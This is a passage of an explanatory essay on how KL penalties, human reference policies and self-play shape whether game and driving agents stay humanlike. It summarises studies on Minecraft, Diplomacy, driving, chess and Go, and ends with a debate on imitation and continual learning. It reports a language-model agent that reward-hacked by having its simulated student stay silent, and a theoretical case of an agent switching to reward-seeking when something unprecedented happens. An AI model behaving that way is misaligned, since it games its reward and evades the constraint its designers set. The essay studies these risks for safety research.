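With VPT's form and $\beta = 0.2$, the agent would take the shortcut 80% of the time even if no person had ever taken it. The usual form would keep an action's probability at zero if it was exactly zero after imitation. We can't compare these values of $\beta$ directly with VPT's weight of 0.2, because that weight depended on how the team scaled the rewards. But they do show that we can infer little about safety from the fact that an agent was trained with a KL penalty, unless the developer also gives the penalty's direction and weight and the size of the rewards.

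### When the penalty refers to an imitation

Even if a developer chose the usual form of the penalty and gave it a large weight, the reference policy would still imitate people imperfectly. Suppose players never open a neighbour's chest, but a clone of them does so by mistake one time in 200. A fine-tuned agent that opens the chest at the same rate would receive no penalty for it.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. The argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler explanations more weight. If the sky in a game has never been green, one explanation of the footage is that players act as they always have, and another is that they do so until the sky turns green, then collect as much reward as possible. The footage fits both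 explanations equally, just as it fitted both the well and the red flag.

Let $\nu$ be the ordinary explanation and $\nu'$ the version that switches. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits to describe, their weights satisfy

$$\frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)} \ge 2^{-\Delta}.$$

With $\Delta = 20$, the imitator gives the switching version at least a millionth of the weight it gives the other version. When the sky does turn green, a reward-seeking agent can behave as the switching version predicts. The total penalty for doing so is at most about 14 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The agent incurs most of it at the switch, since the imitator then predicts that the new behaviour will continue.

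The bound depends on how simple the reward and the new event are, not on how much footage the imitator has seen. More footage leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the benefit grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Another experiment used Mixtral, a language model trained on text. One copy played a student, and a fine-tuned agent played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and a conversation of blank lines had room for many replies. The agent used much of the permitted divergence on the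 first few silences. After those, the original model assigned a higher probability to silence, so staying quiet added little divergence.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the model's training data had a teacher who kept saying nothing to an upset student. The agent therefore probably diverged more from real people than from the model that imitated them. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

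No real network is an ideal imitator, and the paper acknowledges that its experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem. Silence was simple, but its simplicity didn't come from earning a lot of reward, as the theorem requires. The warning to count the total divergence still applies to game agents. A ten-minute Minecraft episode has 12,000 actions, so an average of only 0.001 nats per action adds up to 12 nats, enough to allow a large change at one critical moment.

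They propose using the 2021 imitator that asks for help as the reference. As long as the true policy is still among its leading candidates, that imitator gives zero probability to anything the demonstrators never do, and the penalty then rules it out. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Diplomacy with a human reference

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and usually need allies to win. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied a version in which players can't talk and have to signal through their moves. They cloned human play from recorded games, then trained agents by self-play, that is, against copies of themselves. A KL penalty in the usual form kept planning close to the clone, which stayed fixed throughout training.

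The team tracked each agent's playing strength, and how often its most likely move matched the human move in about 630 games held back from the clone's training. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while its agreement with human moves stayed high. DORA, which used no human data, moved away from human play as training went on, and so did DNVI, which started from a clone of human play but had no penalty for departing from it. This is some of the clearest evidence on whether humanlike play lasts through reinforcement learning, and it suggests that starting from imitation isn't enough to preserve it.

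Sixty-two people then played 200 anonymous games, each with one agent and six humans. An average player would score about 14%. Diplodocus-High scored 27% and DORA scored 13%. Diplodocus-Low, which was trained with a weaker penalty, scored 26%. The margins of error are too wide to show that either Diplodocus agent beats the best people. The agents planned ahead during these games with only a weak penalty, whereas the agreement figures come from the trained network without planning. The agents in these games may therefore have been less humanlike than those figures suggest.

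Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. Two of them named Diplodocus-High as the most humanlike, and the third named Diplodocus-Low. One expert called Diplodocus-High "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", but least wanted to work with it. The same expert preferred Diplodocus-Low, partly because what made it change alliances seemed predictable. One person's opinion of seven games per agent is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a more humanlike agent can be less predictable.

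### Simulated driving with a pinch of human data

Driving has many conventions that reward alone doesn't determine. A car that earns a point for reaching its destination safely can do so on either side of the road, or even in reverse. Since these choices earn about the same reward, a small penalty can determine which one the car makes.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars by self-play, with a penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate just 30 minutes of recorded driving. The recordings contained no steering or pedal inputs, so the researchers inferred them from the car's movement, much as an inverse dynamics model infers keypresses from video. They used only data from the car that carried the sensors, which was an automated vehicle, so some of the driving treated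 as human may have been automated.

With the penalty, the cars' average distance from the recorded paths fell from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share that reached their goals fell by only about 1 percentage point. In new scenarios where all the other cars followed recordings, the collision rate fell from 27% to 15%. The trained cars left the road only 2% to 4% of the time, whereas replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, partly because of noise in the data. Reinforcement can therefore remove flaws in the demonstrations when they reduce reward. It would presumably remove courtesy too if courtesy reduced reward enough.

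In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of human driving data and gave each car the equivalent of about 60 years of simulated practice. They then tested the cars on 10,000 new scenarios with recorded traffic.

| Human driving behind the reference | Collisions the car caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
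| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes was enough to get nearly all the reduction in collisions, but the cars left the road about twice as often as they did without the penalty. In one example, a car trained without human data squeezed through narrow gaps, while one trained with the penalty waited for others to pass. All the cars had the same simple reward, so the reference probably caused the difference.

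If this carries over to other agents, the amount of footage may matter less for durability than whether developers keep comparing the agent with people during later training. But the recorded traffic couldn't react to the car, so these tests don't show whether real drivers would find it easy to predict. The simple reward also deducted a point for collisions and for leaving the road, so it gave the cars little incentive to cause serious harm. Neither experiment tested the case in the formula above, where the harmful action earns more reward.

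### Humanlike driving without human data

Gigaflow (2025) also learned to drive by self-play, but without any human data. Cornelisse and colleagues describe its driving as naturalistic and cautious. Achieving this required nine separately tuned reward terms, and training conditions were also randomized.

As with the navigation agent that passed as human, people still supplied the idea of good behaviour, but through the reward instead of demonstrations. A fine-tuned agent may therefore act like a person because of its reward, even if little of what it learned by imitation has survived. Imitation may still be more convenient, since a clone can also pick up conventions that the reward's designers didn't think of.

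### Preferences and imagined practice

Developers sometimes want an agent to behave less like its demonstrators. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play in Bleeding Edge, a team combat game, using both the screen and players' controller inputs. At the start of a match, players run to one of three jump pads that launch them into the main area. The agent reached a pad in 56% of attempts and, like human players, favoured the middle one.

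Further cloning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, raised the success rate to 89%. An agent trained on those runs alone failed about twice as often. The agent with broader pretraining also recovered better when it drifted off course, so it had kept something useful from ordinary play.

The team then chose one pad as the goal. A program compared runs in pairs, ranking those that reached this pad above those that did not, and faster successful runs above slower ones. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how well a run fits the preferences. With about 100 comparisons, its predictions matched over 90% of new rankings. Reinforcement learning with this reward led the agent to go to the chosen pad consistently.

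This made the agent less like the players as a group but easier to predict. An observer guessing which jump pad it would choose would have been right about a third of the time before and almost always afterwards. The preference for speed might also have removed human detours and pauses, but we couldn't tell that from a count of jump pads.

Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, practised only inside a learned simulation of Minecraft. Danijar Hafner, one of its developers, told the podcast TalkRL that it learned from 2,500 hours of play by OpenAI's contractors, including a record of their actions. The team trained a world model on this data, added a policy by behavioural cloning, and then improved the policy with reinforcement learning inside the world model. Hafner says that cloning on top of the world model already outperformed VPT, and that reinforcement learning helped most with the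 harder tasks on the way to diamonds.

Reinforcement also made the agent much faster at easy tasks, which improved its skill but probably changed the pace it had learned from people. Practising in a simulation built from human play could limit an agent, since the world model has little data on what happens when a player acts very differently from the people in its training data. The agent might also learn a strange trick that works only because of an error in the simulation. Earlier versions of Dreamer corrected such flaws by running the policy in the real environment and retraining on the results. Dreamer 4 can get diamonds without that step, though Hafner says a few rounds of it still help.

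## What happens when the agent becomes better than people

A perfect imitator of a group of players should play about as well as they do on average. Further practice, like Dreamer 4's, can make an agent better than that. But an agent can also outperform the people it imitates without learning anything new, if its developers make it avoid their occasional mistakes, train it on their best moments or run it faster. These methods differ in how much human behaviour they preserve.

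### Removing mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models, two of which played better than the people they had learned from. Each model was trained on games from the chess server Lichess, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned only from written lists of moves, without video or any view of the board. The researchers rated each model from 300 games against Stockfish. The 1000 and 1300 models both reached about 1500, but the 1500 model did not exceed 1500.

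The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest moves. If $p(a)$ is the probability the model has learned for move $a$, it usually plays that move with probability

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Suppose 60% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among four blunders. At $\tau = 0.5$, the model plays the best move 90% of the time, and near zero it always does. Lowering the temperature therefore works like a vote among the players. The two successful models got their high ratings at a temperature of 0.001.

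Without a lower temperature, a perfect clone can't beat its best demonstrator in the paper's theoretical setting. If each of $k$ experts is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, the clone's expected reward is their average, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

Voting also works only if players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. Players' choices in common positions became less varied as the rating cap rose, which fits this explanation.

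An observer would recognise the moves that win such a vote, because people often choose them. The agent also becomes easier to predict, as Maia does when it always plays its most likely move. But its play overall becomes less human, because no group of people is that consistent.

Voting affects conduct as well as skill. A clone at very low temperature would always empty an unguarded chest if 60% of players would, and never if only 40% would. Lowering the temperature therefore removes rare misconduct and makes common misconduct universal. A low-temperature clone of drivers who nearly all roll through stop signs would never stop at one. A game agent could also get stuck wherever players most often press nothing.

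Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways for an imitator to surpass its sources: drawing on different specialists for different tasks, and combining their knowledge. A Minecraft agent might build as well as the best builders and fight as well as the best fighters. People would recognise each skill, even if they had never met anyone with both.

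### Copying people at their best, and faster

General Intuition's training data come from Medal, an app that lets players save the last 30 seconds of a game after something interesting happens. Its users have saved 3.8 billion clips, according to the Latent Space podcast's *World Models & General Intuition* (2025). General Intuition's chief executive said on the podcast that the company's agent learns by pure imitation and inherits exceptional play from these highlights. He contrasted this with a machine inventing a new kind of move.

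Choosing clips for their results also selects for luck. Suppose a long-range shot hits once in 100 attempts, and players save half their hits but only one in 1,000 misses. About 83% of the saved shots are then hits. A clone trained on these clips may learn to attempt the shot as if it usually worked, without the accuracy to hit it. An observer used to ordinary players would recognise the shot but be surprised by how often the agent tried it. Highlights probably also leave out much considerate behaviour, since few players save clips of themselves waiting for a slower teammate.

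Developers can also run an agent faster or in many copies, which increases what it gets done without changing its decisions. A million copies at 100 times human speed would get through 100 million hours of activity every hour. If people commit some harmful act once in a billion hours, that many agents that faithfully imitated people would commit it about every ten hours. Each act might be of a familiar kind, but people would have little time to respond. VPT at 100 times its normal speed would take 2,000 actions a second. Cars and robot arms can't be sped up like this, so the problem mainly concerns agents that act in software.

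### Human games and self-play in Go

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, learned the board game Go from expert human moves and then from playing against itself. The second stage trained it to win instead of to predict people's moves (Silver 2016). AlphaGo also searched ahead during games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, four games to one.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The paper also measures how often a network's highest-ranked move matched the one a human professional had played.

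| Network | Training | Agreement with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller version | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |

The differences are small, considering that self-play produced a far stronger player. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero also matched professionals' moves slightly more often than the smaller one, so agreement did not always fall as skill rose. But these figures describe the networks' output before any search, and AlphaGo Zero chose its moves by searching. The paper gives no equivalent figure for the original AlphaGo after its self-play, so it doesn't show how much agreement remains when training starts from human games.

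An average can also hide the most important moves. AlphaGo Zero discovered several corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It learned to handle "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training, so anyone who had assumed earlier that it could handle them because it played well otherwise would have been wrong.

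AlphaGo surprised experts even though it had started from human games. In the second game against Lee, professional commentators at first suspected that its 37th move was a mistake. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won, and experts came to admire the move. DeepMind (2017) describes further unconventional strategies and creative moves in AlphaGo Zero's play. Professionals later adopted some of the programs' ideas, and this change in human play made those moves less surprising.

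A surprising move in Go harms nobody, and experts can study it for years. But a pedestrian has only a second or two to interpret a car's unfamiliar manoeuvre, and may have to get out of the way before knowing whether it was skilful or a mistake.

An agent's agreement with people can also rise before it falls. *DouZero* (2021) describes a program that learned the Chinese card game DouDizhu purely by self-play. Its agreement with recorded human moves improved for five days, then dropped sharply while the program was still getting stronger.

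DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, stayed closer to human play. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, then trained against other agents with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Like Diplodocus in Diplomacy, it became very strong while keeping this human reference, and it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. But there are no recordings of people in situations that only a superhuman player reaches, so a human reference is a poor guide there.

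### Whether imitation alone can keep up

In a series of forum debates, the researcher Cole Wyeth argued that faithful imitation is the easiest route to a safe and powerful AI. A model that imitates a person well enough would act on that person's values without anyone writing them down. Developers could run it faster as computers improved, and would have good reason to trust it with research on making stronger systems safe. Wyeth accepts that the imitation would have to stay accurate in new situations and over long periods, which is hard.

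Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that a model trained only to imitate a person lacks the person's ability to keep learning. People's brains change as they work on a new problem for months. The imitator's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it must handle anything new with its temporary memory. Developers could add continual learning, which lets a system keep updating itself from experience. But the agent would then be only partly a product of imitation, and an argument that pure imitators are safe would no longer cover it. Byrnes gave the example of a Pac-Man agent trained to imitate players who are kind to the ghosts. If it then started learning from the game's score, it would soon stop being kind.

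Wyeth replied that he meant an agent trained only by imitation, with better methods that also reproduce how people learn. Byrnes suggested that if this worked, developers could run a million fast copies of one trustworthy person. Wyeth doubted that an imitation would stay faithful for 1,000 years, since no human has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be. A copy running at 100 times human speed would reach that age in ten years. Wyeth thought many shorter runs in parallel would be useful but less capable than easier alternatives, and that people would eventually want a way to exceed human ability.

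Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play. Researchers would show a model how AlphaZero improved from beginner to grandmaster, then have the model continue that improvement to a far superhuman level without updating its weights. Byrnes and Wyeth both thought this would fail with present methods. Wyeth expected a future imitator to succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero had. Byrnes thought no imitator could reproduce such long-term learning, whether the learner it imitated was a program or a scientist.

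In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes describes a similar experiment, which nobody has run, with a language model. Developers would remove every trace of linear algebra from its training data, then give it textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it would fail on hard questions the books don't answer directly, because each idea depends on several earlier ones and the model can carry out only a fixed number of steps in a row before it writes its next word. A commenter replies that the model could write itself explanations and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. Byrnes answers that it would have to understand those notes in the same limited number of steps.

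Existing video-pretrained agents seem especially open to Byrnes's objection. VPT remembers only seconds of play and can't write notes. Even FDM-1 couldn't take in a whole video series of a beginner becoming an expert Minecraft player, which may last dozens of hours. The agent would see many moments from that person's learning, but never the whole change at once.

Byrnes is also right that any later learning needs its own safety argument. Wyeth's proposal would avoid needing one only if the agent's learning faithfully copied human learning, which nobody knows how to achieve. The dispute over capability is less settled because it depends on methods that don't exist yet and experiments nobody has run.

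AI developers disagree about how hard continual learning will be. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks it may be easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many existing methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume the model doesn't change. If a video-pretrained agent kept learning after release, a January test that found it humanlike might be weak evidence of how it behaves by June.

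Standard Intelligence's plans involve both imitation and further learning. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company compares the superhuman computer use it expects from video pretraining to language models' superhuman performance on coding tasks. Those models owe much of their coding skill to reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't imply that imitation alone will be enough. The company also wants to build "general learners", which would explore new environments and develop skills far beyond their training data.

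The company's doubts about current alignment techniques concern learners of this kind. It is studying small versions of the problem in controlled environments and hopes to develop a science of alignment for such learners. Focusing on these learners makes sense because a system that explores and builds new skills will increasingly encounter situations that no demonstrator faced.
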